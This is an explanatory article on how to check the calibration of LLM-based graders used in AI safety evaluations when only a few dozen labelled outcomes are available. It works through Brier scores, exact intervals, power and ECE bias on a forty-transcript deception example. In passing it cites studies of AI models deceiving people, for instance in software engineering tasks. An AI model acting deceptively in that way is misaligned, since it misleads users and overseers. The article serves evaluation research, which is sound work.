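# Checking the calibration of model-based graders with only a few dozen outcomes

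## What does it mean for a grader to be calibrated?

A model-based grader is a large language model (LLM) that reads another model's output and judges whether it shows some behaviour, such as deception or compliance with a harmful request. Researchers also call it an autograder or an LLM judge. Graders are common in AI safety testing because a single evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, more than a team of people could read.

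A grader that gives probabilities instead of a plain yes or no is calibrated if the behaviour it looks for is present in about 80% of the transcripts it rates at 80%, and likewise at every other rating. People rely on calibration when, for example, they send every transcript rated above 50% to a human reviewer, or average the probabilities to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Checking calibration requires an outcome for each transcript, which is the verified answer, recorded as 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if it is not. Outcomes usually come from human experts.

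### What a grader takes in and puts out

*Model Grading*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes a typical set-up. The grader receives the question given to the tested model, the model's answer, a criterion and grading instructions. For a behaviour such as sycophancy, which has no reference answer, the evaluator describes the behaviour in the prompt. The grader reasons in text and ends with a letter, C for correct or I for incorrect, which the software extracts. This grade does not include a probability that the answer is correct. The software's metrics count an optional partial-credit grade as 0.5, but this means that the answer is half right, not that it has an even chance of being right.

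The simplest way to get a probability from a grader is to ask for one. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a common prompt in which the model sees a question and a proposed answer and states its confidence from 0 to 100, which the researchers divide by 100. Such prompts often ask for confidence in a verdict, so the number may need converting. A grader that answers "not deceptive, 90% confident" has given deception a probability of 0.1. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that models' stated confidences cluster, mostly between 80% and 100% and on multiples of five. Asking for a phrase like "unlikely" instead of a number is worse, because *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities to such phrases than people do.

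Token probabilities are another candidate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some providers make these numbers available. One can ask the grader to answer "True" or "False" and read off the probability of "True". This number is formally a probability, but it need not match the frequency of the behaviour. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that judges' token probabilities saturate above 0.999 when the judge writes its answer in a structured format, and that three small open models were more confident when they were wrong. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested token probabilities and probabilities the judge stated on request, using 490 pairs of responses where the judge had to say which was better. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.12 on average,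 and the token probabilities by 0.27. In the lowest group, the token probabilities averaged 0.03 for a response that won 31% of the time.

A third option is to run the grader several times with some randomness and take the share of runs that answer "yes". This share measures how consistent the grader is. It works as a probability only if the grader's answers vary on the cases it is likely to get wrong, and a grader that wrongly answers "yes" in all ten runs still gets a share of 1. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with the share of ten votes on human preference data, and neither was better overall. For a judge built on Qwen 32B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.19 with stated confidence and 0.07 with vote share. For a judge built on Llama 70B, stated confidence did better, with a gap of 0.12 compared with 0.22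 for vote share.

Many safety graders give none of these and produce a score instead. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present an Anthropic tool whose judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how much of a given behaviour it contains, with 7 or above counted as positive. The score reflects degree as well as certainty, so a 7 does not mean 70%, and turning it into a probability requires fitting it to outcomes. They assess the judge's calibration mainly by reporting a rank correlation of 0.86 between its scores and human scores on 40 transcripts. This shows that the judge and the humans put the transcripts in a similar order, which is useful to know but does not establish that the judge is calibrated.

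A grader's stated probabilities, token probabilities and vote shares can each be read as a probability, and each may be well or badly calibrated regardless of the others. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make a similar point about a model's confidence signals in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and ask evaluators to name the signal they tested.

### The definition, and forty transcripts

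Write Y for the outcome and p for the probability that the grader states. The grader is calibrated if, for every p that it uses,

P(Y = 1 | stated p) = p.

The medical literature on risk scores uses the same formula, for instance in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, treat this definition as the universal standard for yes-or-no outcomes, although there are several competing definitions of calibration for forecasts of quantities such as temperature.

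Calibration is a property of a grader's ratings across a group of cases. A single transcript rated at 0.8 either shows the behaviour or does not, and neither result proves the grader wrong. Calibration also depends on where the transcripts come from. A grader that is calibrated on a test set in which half the transcripts are deceptive may assign probabilities that are far too high on ordinary traffic, where deception is rare.

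The probability p must also be the probability of the behaviour, not the grader's confidence in its own verdict. Suppose a grader states 0.1 for ten transcripts, none of which shows the behaviour, and 0.9 for ten others, of which eight do. Its verdicts are right 18 times out of 20, which matches a confidence of 90%. Yet both stated probabilities are too high by 0.1. Pooling the verdicts hides these errors because the grader is underconfident in its first ten verdicts and equally overconfident in the other ten.

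The remaining definitions use an invented data set in which a grader reads forty transcripts for deception. It assigns one of four probabilities to each transcript, using each probability ten times. Experts then establish the outcomes.

| Stated probability | Transcripts | Showing the behaviour | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
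| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |
| All | 40 | 18 | 0.45 |

The observed frequencies rise with the stated probabilities, but less steeply. The behaviour was more common than stated in the two low groups and less common than stated in the two high ones. This is the pattern of overconfidence, in which stated probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. However, with ten transcripts per row, chance alone could produce gaps this large.

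### Accuracy, discrimination and agreement

People often use three other measures in place of calibration. One is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. If the grader flags everything above 0.5, it is correct on 12 of the 20 transcripts it flags and 14 of the 20 it passes, so its accuracy is 65%.

Discrimination is the grader's ability to give higher probabilities to transcripts that show the behaviour than to those that do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive transcript has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Here the AUROC is 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

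Agreement statistics compare the grader's verdicts with human verdicts. The most common is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The grader flags half the transcripts and 45% are positive, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.5. Observed agreement is 0.65, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.30. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows why correcting for chance is worthwhile. A judge agreed with the author on task success in 36 of 54 cases, but a judge giving the same answer every time would also have agreed in 36. Kappa was 0.26.

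If the four stated probabilities were 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99 instead, every transcript would keep its place in the order and its side of the 0.5 line, so accuracy, AUROC and kappa would stay the same. Calibration would be much worse, because the behaviour appears in 40% of the transcripts that the grader would now rate at 2%. A grader that assigns 0.45 to every transcript is calibrated, because 0.45 is the overall frequency of the behaviour, but it cannot distinguish between transcripts, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its kappa is 0.

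Real graders show the first kind of mismatch. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models, which screen text for unsafe content. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces. Qwen3Guard also had a substantially higher rate of errors made with over 90% confidence. A grader with a good kappa can also be poorly calibrated. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) accepted a deception judge only if its kappa against human labels was at least 0.70, among other conditions. That is a sensible requirement for verdicts, but it doesn't show whether any probability from the same judge would be usable.

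*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models that predict heart disease over ten years. They ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. But the model with the slightly higher AUROC overestimated risk, so at the usual treatment threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the calibrated model. A grader with the same fault would nearly double the reviewers' workload.

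### The right average, the right slope, the right curve

Van Calster and colleagues rank degrees of calibration by how strict they are. The weakest requires that the average stated probability equal the overall frequency of the behaviour. In the forty transcripts, the average is 0.475 and the frequency is 0.45, so the grader comes close. This could be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know how common deception is in that set.

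The next requirement concerns the slope, which shows whether the stated probabilities are spread out by the right amount. To find it, one converts each p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression:

log odds of the behaviour = a + b × log odds of p.

A calibrated grader has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1. If the slope is below 1, the stated probabilities are too extreme, and if it is above 1, they are too close to 50%. For the forty transcripts, b is about 0.48, which indicates considerable overconfidence if the effect is real. The slope reveals errors at the low and high ends that mostly cancelled in the average.

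Under the full definition, a grader is calibrated if, for every probability p it states, the behaviour occurs in a fraction p of the cases given that probability. The calibration curve plots the true frequency of the behaviour against p, so a calibrated grader's curve is the diagonal. Such a grader also has the right average and slope, but a grader can have both and still miss the diagonal, for example if its curve bends above the line in one place and below it in another. Checking the slope takes more outcomes than checking the average, and checking the full curve takes more still.

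Van Calster and colleagues list a fourth level of calibration, which they call utopian, at which the probabilities are right for every combination of inputs. A grader's probabilities would have to be right separately for long and short transcripts, for code and conversation, and for every combination of these and other features.

### The Brier score

The Brier score puts calibration and discrimination into one number. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

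Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower mean squared error is better. Of the ten transcripts graded 0.1, two have a squared error of 0.81 and eight have 0.01, for a sum of 1.70. The groups at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 add 2.50, 2.60 and 2.50. The total is 9.30, and dividing by the 40 transcripts gives a mean of 0.2325.

That number means little without something to compare it with. The natural reference is the score from assigning the base rate, 0.45, to every transcript, which is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The grader improves on this by only 6%. The modified grader, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99, would score 0.339, far worse than the constant, even though it sorts the transcripts equally well. The Brier score penalizes these exaggerated probabilities because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability (Thorarinsdottir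 and Schuhen, 2017, *Verification*).

A formula that *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) takes from Murphy's work of 1973 shows where the 6% comes from. It splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate term.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, here (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.0175. Resolution is the average squared distance of the groups' frequencies from 0.45, here 0.0325, and it improves the score when the grader separates likely cases from unlikely ones. The base-rate term is 0.2475, the constant forecast's score. The grader's score is therefore 0.0175 − 0.0325 + 0.2475 = 0.2325. Its probabilities carry some information about which transcripts are deceptive, but they are too extreme, and the resulting miscalibration cancels more than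 half of the gain from resolution.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns against the common mistake of treating the total Brier score as a measure of calibration alone. A model that discriminates well can have a low score despite poor calibration. A score close to the base-rate value doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad, because perfect probabilities would also produce that score if every case truly had about the same risk.

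### Where outcomes come from, and why they are few

The discussion so far has taken the 18 positives and 22 negatives as given, but in practice collecting them takes the most work. Most come from people who read transcripts. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which measures deception in software engineering tasks, two researchers independently labelled 100 responses and a third settled the disagreements. The first two agreed 92% of the time on one type of deception and 90% on the other, so even careful labels contain some errors. Replacing people with more AI judges does not solve the problem. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) used three additional models to judge 600 responses and still cautioned that "Agreement between judges is not accuracy".

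Researchers can also plant the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues wrote system prompts that gave models ten different quirks. For nine of the ten, their judge scored the prompted models higher than the same models without the prompts. The exception was self-promotion, which the unprompted model showed about as often. With a planted behaviour, the researcher knows what the model was set up to do, but someone must still confirm that a given transcript shows the behaviour and that the matching transcript from the unmodified model does not.

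Some facts can be verified afterwards. If a model claims that its code works, we can run the tests. Such checks are easy to run and can produce thousands of outcomes, but they establish only that a statement was false. Deception also involves an intention to mislead, and a false claim may be an honest mistake.

Labelled sets are small because labelling takes expert time. The deception judge with the kappa threshold of 0.70 was checked against 60 human-labelled items, and the 40 transcripts for *Bloom* covered 12 behaviours, or three to four transcripts each. Examples of rare behaviours take even more time to collect. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts, a team has to read about 1,000 of them to find ten examples.

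For the most worrying behaviours, even experts may be unable to determine the correct label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception they can confidently label. A model that misleads someone in a test may be playing a role the prompt suggested or repeating a reflex from training. To rule out these explanations, Smith and colleagues would change the prompt in ways that should alter the model's beliefs and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly, so labelling a single example would require a small experiment.

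## How much can a few dozen outcomes show?

Because labels are expensive, a researcher may have to judge a grader on 20 to 60 outcomes. Chance can shift the results of such a small sample considerably, and the binomial distribution shows by how much. Suppose the behaviour is present in a fraction θ of all transcripts that receive a certain stated probability. If a researcher labels n of them, the chance of finding exactly k positives is

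P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k).

If a calibrated grader rates ten transcripts at 0.9, there is a 35% chance that all ten will be positive and a 7% chance that seven or fewer will be. The 7 out of 10 in the top group of the forty transcripts is therefore somewhat unlucky for a calibrated grader, but not very surprising. Both percentages hold only if the labels are right and the transcripts are independent, and a later section discusses reasons to doubt this.

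### Exact intervals

A confidence interval reverses the question and gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the result. The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, comes straight from the binomial formula. For 7 positives out of 10, its lower limit is the value of θ at which seven or more positives would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the value at which seven or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Software finds both limits as quantiles of the beta distribution:

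lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)
upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

For 7 of 10, the interval runs from 35% to 93%. The other groups are no better.

| Stated probability | Positives | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 0.3 | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
| 0.6 | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 0.9 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

Every stated probability lies inside its interval, so no single row shows that the grader is miscalibrated. But the bottom row is also compatible with a true rate of 40%, which would make a rating of 0.9 far too high. Pooling all forty transcripts narrows the interval only to 29% to 62%, and that interval is for the overall frequency of deception, not its frequency at any particular rating.

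If a researcher finds no positives, the upper limit has a simple formula. For 0 of 30, it is the θ that solves (1 − θ)^30 = 0.025, which is 1 − 0.025^(1/30), or about 12%. Suppose the grader rated each of those thirty transcripts at 0.01 for deception. Even with no deception found in any of them, the true rate could be more than ten times the stated one.

### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars use a simpler formula, which treats the observed frequency as if it followed a normal distribution:

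k/n ± 1.96 × √[(k/n)(1 − k/n) / n].

The central limit theorem justifies the standard 95% confidence interval (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) for large samples, but in small samples the interval can be absurd. If a behaviour occurs in 0 of 30 trials, the interval has zero width, which would mean the researcher could be certain that the behaviour never occurs. If it occurs in 9 of 10, the interval runs from 71% to 109%.

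The formula is also unreliable when its results look sensible. If the true rate is 90% and the researcher labels ten transcripts, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time. Most of the failures occur when all ten are positive, because the interval then shrinks to exactly 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this problem for language model benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracy values at random between 0 and 1 and, for each value, simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then measured each kind of interval's coverage, which is how often it contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, the normal-theory 95% interval had a coverage of only 92.5%, and its coverage was lower still with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times, also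 failed, which makes sense because resampling ten positives can only produce ten positives.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing it with either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval still uses a normal approximation, but computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed frequency. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution, Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). For 7 successes in 10, the Wilson interval is 40% to 89% and the Bayesian interval is 39% to 89%. They advise against the exact interval because it is wider than necessary on average, although it is the only one of the three that guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate. The Bayesian interval had an advantage in the main simulation, which drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution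 that the method assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small samples, erring on the side of caution.

For a grader, the choice among these three matters much less than avoiding the normal-theory formula. All three give an upper limit between 11% and 12% for 0 of 30.

### The chance of detecting a real error

Power is the chance that a test detects a miscalibration of a given size. Suppose the grader rated all forty transcripts at 0.9, which is the best case for the test because every label then helps to check the same rating. A calibrated grader would have four misses (transcripts without the behaviour) on average. It would have seven or more about 10% of the time, so treating seven misses as evidence of overconfidence would produce too many false alarms by the usual 5% standard. It would have eight or more only 4.2% of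 the time, so the researcher rejects calibration at eight or more misses.

Now suppose the true rate is 0.8. The grader has eight misses on average, and the chance of eight or more is 56%. The test therefore overlooks a ten-point error almost half the time. Its power depends heavily on the size of the error:

| True rate when the grader states 0.9 | Chance of rejecting calibration |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 24% |
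| 0.80 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 82% |
| 0.70 | 94% |

This test checks only for too many misses. A two-sided test, which also checks for too few, needs the upper cut-off raised to nine misses to keep false alarms below 5%, which lowers its power against a true rate of 0.8 to 41%. The one-sided test would reach 81% power with 78 transcripts and a cut-off of 13 misses.

Graders rarely give every transcript the same rating, and power falls when the ratings are spread out. Only ten of the forty transcripts have a rating of 0.9. With ten cases, the cut-off has to be four misses, because a calibrated grader would have three or more misses 7% of the time. The power against a true rate of 0.8 is then 12%.

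Combining the groups recovers some of this loss. However, the researcher has to estimate the calibration slope, because an overconfident grader's errors partly cancel in the overall average. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give a large-sample formula for its variance:

variance of slope = (1/n) × E(W) / [E(W) × E(Wη²) − E(Wη)²],

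where η is the log odds of the stated probability p, W is p(1 − p), and E means the average over cases. For a calibrated grader with the ratings in our example, the standard error is about 0.31. Its estimated slope would therefore fall anywhere between about 0.4 and 1.6 in 95% of samples. The slope of 0.48 found in the forty transcripts is near the bottom of this range, so it hints at overconfidence, and how strong the hint looks depends on the test one uses.

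If the true slope were 0.7, a rating of 0.9 would correspond to a true rate of 82%, an error close to the one in the power calculation above. A rough normal approximation puts the power to detect that slope with forty transcripts between 10% and 33%, depending on the form of the test. The approximation is unreliable at this sample size, but a more exact calculation is unlikely to show adequate power.

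### The rarer class sets the limit

A set of 4,000 labelled transcripts sounds far more informative than a set of 40, but this isn't true if the behaviour is rare. Consider the ratio of observed to expected positives, which is 1 if the grader's average is right. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, give the standard error of its logarithm as

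√[(1 − φ) / (nφ)],

where φ is the frequency of the behaviour, so that nφ is the number of positives. With 4,000 transcripts and a frequency of 1%, there are 40 positives and the standard error is 0.16. With 40 transcripts of which half are positive, the standard error is also 0.16. The larger set takes a hundred times as much reading and estimates the ratio no better. In both cases the 95% interval extends from about 27% below the estimate to 36% above it.

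The slope formula reflects the same limit through W, which is 0.25 for a transcript rated 0.5 but only 0.01 for one rated 0.01. Researchers usually learn little from a transcript whose outcome was almost certain beforehand. The negatives can also be the rarer class. If a team labels only transcripts that the grader flagged, and 37 of the 40 turn out to be deceptive, everything the team learns about false alarms comes from three transcripts.

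For this reason, medical statisticians often treat the number of events, meaning patients who have the outcome, as the effective sample size. This measure is imperfect because precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread, as Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) found by simulating validation studies in *External validation of clinical prediction models*. When the predictions were close together, the 95% interval for the calibration slope was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events. The slope estimate would also be imprecise for a grader that gives nearly every transcript a similar rating.

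### What medicine asks for

Medical researchers have faced this question for longer, because they check risk models on new patients before doctors rely on them. A common rule is to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. Pavlou and colleagues trace this rule to Vergouwe and colleagues, who wanted 80% power at the 5% significance level to detect a specified change in a model's performance, such as a change of 0.1 in the AUROC.

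Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models that predict heart disease or diabetes on samples from a database of more than two million British patients. For each of twelve sample sizes, containing from 5 to 1,000 events, they drew 10,000 samples and compared the results with those from the whole database. They concluded that a study needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. With ten or fewer events, they could barely assess calibration. One model overestimated the risk of its highest-risk patients, and the full size of the overestimate was not visible even in samples with 1,000 events.

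More recent work replaces fixed rules with a target precision. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024), the researcher chooses how wide the confidence interval for each measure may be, calculates the sample size each measure requires, and uses the largest. The paper's example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. An interval no wider than 0.3 for the calibration slope required 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated. The ratio of observed to expected outcomes required only 423 patients.

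Riley and colleagues also simulated 100 studies of this model with 100 patients each, assuming the model was perfectly calibrated. At a stated risk of 0.9, the estimated calibration curves ranged from about 0.6 to 1. A researcher who saw just one of these curves could easily have concluded that the model was badly overconfident.

These calculations treat the model's true performance as known, although the study is meant to measure it. Sadatsafavi and colleagues replace the assumed values with probability distributions. They also require a 90% chance that the intervals will be as narrow as planned, rather than requiring only that they be narrow enough on average. For the same covid-19 model, 522 patients were enough to meet every requirement except the one for the slope, which took 1,181.

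They still recommended a sample of 522. Increasing it to 1,181 would have raised the expected gain in net benefit by only 8.8%. Net benefit measures how useful a model is for decisions by weighing the cases it catches against its false alarms. The calibration curves from the smaller sample also stayed mostly within 0.1 of the truth, except at extreme predictions.

### Do these standards suit graders?

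The statistics are the same whether a probability comes from a risk model or a language model. With ratings spread as in the forty transcripts, forty labels give a slope interval about 1.2 wide, and narrowing it to 0.3 would take about 650 labels. Showing that a grader is well calibrated across its whole range therefore requires samples about as large as those required in medicine, which is far more than a few dozen outcomes.

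The targets are a matter of judgement, as Riley and colleagues acknowledge, but they say a calibration curve should at least be precise around the thresholds where people make decisions. If a team sends every transcript rated above 0.5 to a reviewer, whether a rating of 0.5 is accurate matters much more than whether 0.95 should have been 0.9. Sadatsafavi and colleagues needed 306 patients for a 90% chance of correctly identifying the best way to use the covid-19 model at one threshold, about a quarter of the number needed for the slope. The sample size needed therefore depends heavily on the purpose of the check, although 306 is still far more than forty.

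Graders can also make much larger errors than the ones these medical studies plan for. Suppose forty transcripts all had a stated probability of 0.03 and a true rate of 31%, like the lowest token probabilities in the previous section's comparison of response pairs. A test that rejected calibration at four or more positives would detect the error more than 99.9% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Overconfidence is also easier to detect near certainty than an error of the same size elsewhere. If a grader states 0.99 when the true rate is 0.89 or 0.9, a test that rejects calibration at three or more misses in forty has at least 78% power, compared with 56% for the ten-point error at 0.9.

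An evaluator also has more freedom than many medical researchers to choose which cases to label. Concentrating forty labels near one important threshold gives a much better estimate of calibration there than spreading them over the whole range, but it leaves the rest of the curve unchecked. However, changing the grader's prompt or underlying model may change its calibration, so the evaluator may have to reuse a large set of labels for several versions or collect a new one.

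The medical standards are therefore right for a claim that a grader is well calibrated, but too strict for a search for serious faults. A team with forty outcomes can reasonably look for such faults.

### Why "no significant miscalibration" is weak evidence

A calibration test on forty outcomes can miss real miscalibration. In the example with all forty transcripts rated at 0.9, a grader whose true rate is 0.8 still passes the test 44% of the time. If a researcher gets a p-value above 0.05 and reports no significant miscalibration, readers may wrongly conclude that the test showed the grader to be calibrated.

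Suppose the researcher finds six misses. The grader passes, because six is below the cut-off of eight. But exactly six misses is slightly more likely if the grader is off by ten points (12.5%, at a true rate of 0.8) than if it is perfectly calibrated (10.7%, at a true rate of 0.9).

Collins and colleagues argue that validation studies should mainly estimate performance and report the uncertainty, with significance tests secondary. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a value exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes it. "No significant miscalibration" therefore means only that the stated probability lies inside the interval, which in a small sample also contains many other values.

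An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the grader is calibrated. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest error acceptable in practice, and then tests the hypothesis that the true error is at least that large. The researcher can claim calibration within the margin only if the test rejects this hypothesis. At the usual 5% level, this requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the error to lie inside the margin.

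With a margin of ten points, a grader that outputs 0.9 must have a true rate above 0.8. The upper end of the margin is 1, which no rate can exceed. If the true rate were exactly 0.8, the chance of three or fewer misses in forty would be 2.8%, and of four or fewer, 7.6%. The grader therefore passes only if it has three or fewer misses. A perfectly calibrated grader would pass only 42% of the time.

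Together, the two tests divide the possible results into three groups. Zero to three misses are evidence that the grader is calibrated to within ten points, and eight or more are evidence that it is overconfident. Four to seven misses are inconclusive on both tests, and a perfectly calibrated grader gets a result in this range slightly more than half the time.

Ratings near the middle are even harder to check, because outcomes vary most there. If the grader rates all forty transcripts at 0.6, ruling out a true rate of 0.5 requires at least 26 positives, and ruling out 0.7 requires 22 or fewer. No result can meet both conditions, so forty outcomes cannot establish calibration within ten points at that rating. With about 200 transcripts, all rated at 0.6, a calibrated grader would have an 80% chance of passing both tests.

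## Why do calibration plots and error scores mislead in small samples?

The tests in the previous section each checked a single stated probability. Most papers on calibration check the whole range of probabilities at once, using a plot called the reliability diagram and a summary number called the expected calibration error (ECE). With only forty outcomes, both make even a perfectly calibrated grader look poorly calibrated.

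### Building the diagram and the score

A reliability diagram groups transcripts into bins by the grader's stated probability and plots one point for each bin. The point's horizontal position is the average stated probability in the bin, and its height is the observed frequency of the behaviour there. If the grader is calibrated and the sample is large, the points lie close to the diagonal.

The grader in our example uses only four probabilities, so each can have its own bin. The points are (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.7). The first two lie above the diagonal and the last two below it, as they would for an overconfident grader.

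The ECE averages the vertical distances between the points and the diagonal, weighting each bin b by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed frequency in b − average stated probability in b|.

With ten transcripts in each bin, the average calibration error across the four bins is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.125. Taken at face value, this means the grader's probabilities are wrong by 12.5 percentage points on average.

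### A calibrated grader does not score zero

Suppose the grader is perfectly calibrated, so the behaviour occurs in 90% of the transcripts it rates at 0.9. Ten such transcripts will include exactly nine positives only 39% of the time, and otherwise the point will be off the diagonal. The ECE counts only the size of each gap, so the errors from samples with eight positives and samples with ten don't cancel out over many samples. The average gap is 0.07 for the groups at 0.9 and 0.1, 0.11 for the group at 0.3, and 0.12 for the group at 0.6.

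A perfectly calibrated grader with these ratings would therefore have an average ECE of 0.093. Its ECE would be exactly zero in only 1% of samples and 0.125 or more in about 30%, so the score in our example would not be unusual for such a grader.

The bias is always upward because the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality). If a bin's true gap is g, the measured gap is |g + noise|, and its average cannot be lower than |g|. For a calibrated grader and a bin with m cases, a good approximation to the average gap is

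0.8 × √[p(1 − p) / m].

The bias shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. With the four ratings in our example, bringing a calibrated grader's average ECE down to 0.02 would take about 950 transcripts.

If the grader is miscalibrated, the ECE's bias is smaller, because chance rarely moves a point to the other side of the diagonal. If the true frequencies were the observed ones (0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7), the true error would be 0.125, and the ECE would average 0.155 over repeated samples of forty. The observed ECE of 0.125 is about halfway between this average and the 0.093 average for a calibrated grader, so the score alone gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

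Anyone who reports an ECE from so few outcomes should also report the average ECE that a calibrated grader would get with the same ratings and bins. A short simulation can estimate this average, and without it readers will compare the score with zero.

### The number of bins changes the answer

When a grader uses many different probabilities, the researcher has to choose the bins. More bins leave fewer cases in each, which increases the bias. The table below shows this for the forty transcripts. For the last two rows, we assume that the ratings within each group differ by tiny amounts, so that finer bins can separate them.

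| Bins | Transcripts per bin | Average ECE of a calibrated grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.093 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.144 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.315 |

In the last row, each "observed frequency" is a single outcome, 0 or 1, so the score no longer measures calibration. A transcript rated at 0.6, for example, has a gap of at least 0.4 whatever the outcome.

Too few bins cause the opposite problem, because real errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a researcher uses three bins with boundaries at 0.25 and 0.75. The groups at 0.3 and 0.6 then share a bin with an average stated probability of 0.45. Nine of its twenty transcripts are positive, so the observed frequency is also 0.45 and the point lies on the diagonal. The ECE falls to 0.075, whereas three bins with boundaries at one third and two thirds give an ECE of 0.125.

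Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, prove both halves of this for graders whose ratings vary continuously. On average, the measured ECE is at least as large as the true error of the binned ratings, which is itself no larger than the true error of the original ratings. The measured score can therefore be too high or too low overall. For B bins of equal width, they show that its average distance from the true error is at most

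(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n),

where L is the steepest slope of the calibration curve. The first term is the cost of coarse bins and the second is the cost of noise. Balancing them gives a number of bins that grows with the cube root of n. This is useful advice for large samples. With forty cases and L = 1, however, the bound is smallest at about eight bins, where it guarantees only that the ECE will be within 0.78 of the truth on average. The actual error is usually far smaller, but the formula cannot tell a researcher with forty labels how many bins to use.

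The diagram's appearance is just as sensitive to the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, for 92 days in the summer of 2016. The diagrams for one forecasting method looked drastically different with nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins. Bins with equal numbers of cases don't fully solve the problem, because several cases may share the forecast value at the boundary between two bins.

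### How large is the bias in practice?

Nobody can measure the bias of the ECE directly on real data, because a real model's true calibration error is unknown. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) instead measured it on simulated data that resembled the output of real models. For each of ten image classifiers, covering four designs and three data sets, they fitted one curve to the distribution of confidence scores and another to the relationship between confidence and accuracy. These two curves determine the true calibration error exactly. They then drew 1,000 simulated data sets at each sample size, computed the ECE of each, and subtracted the true error from the average to get the bias.

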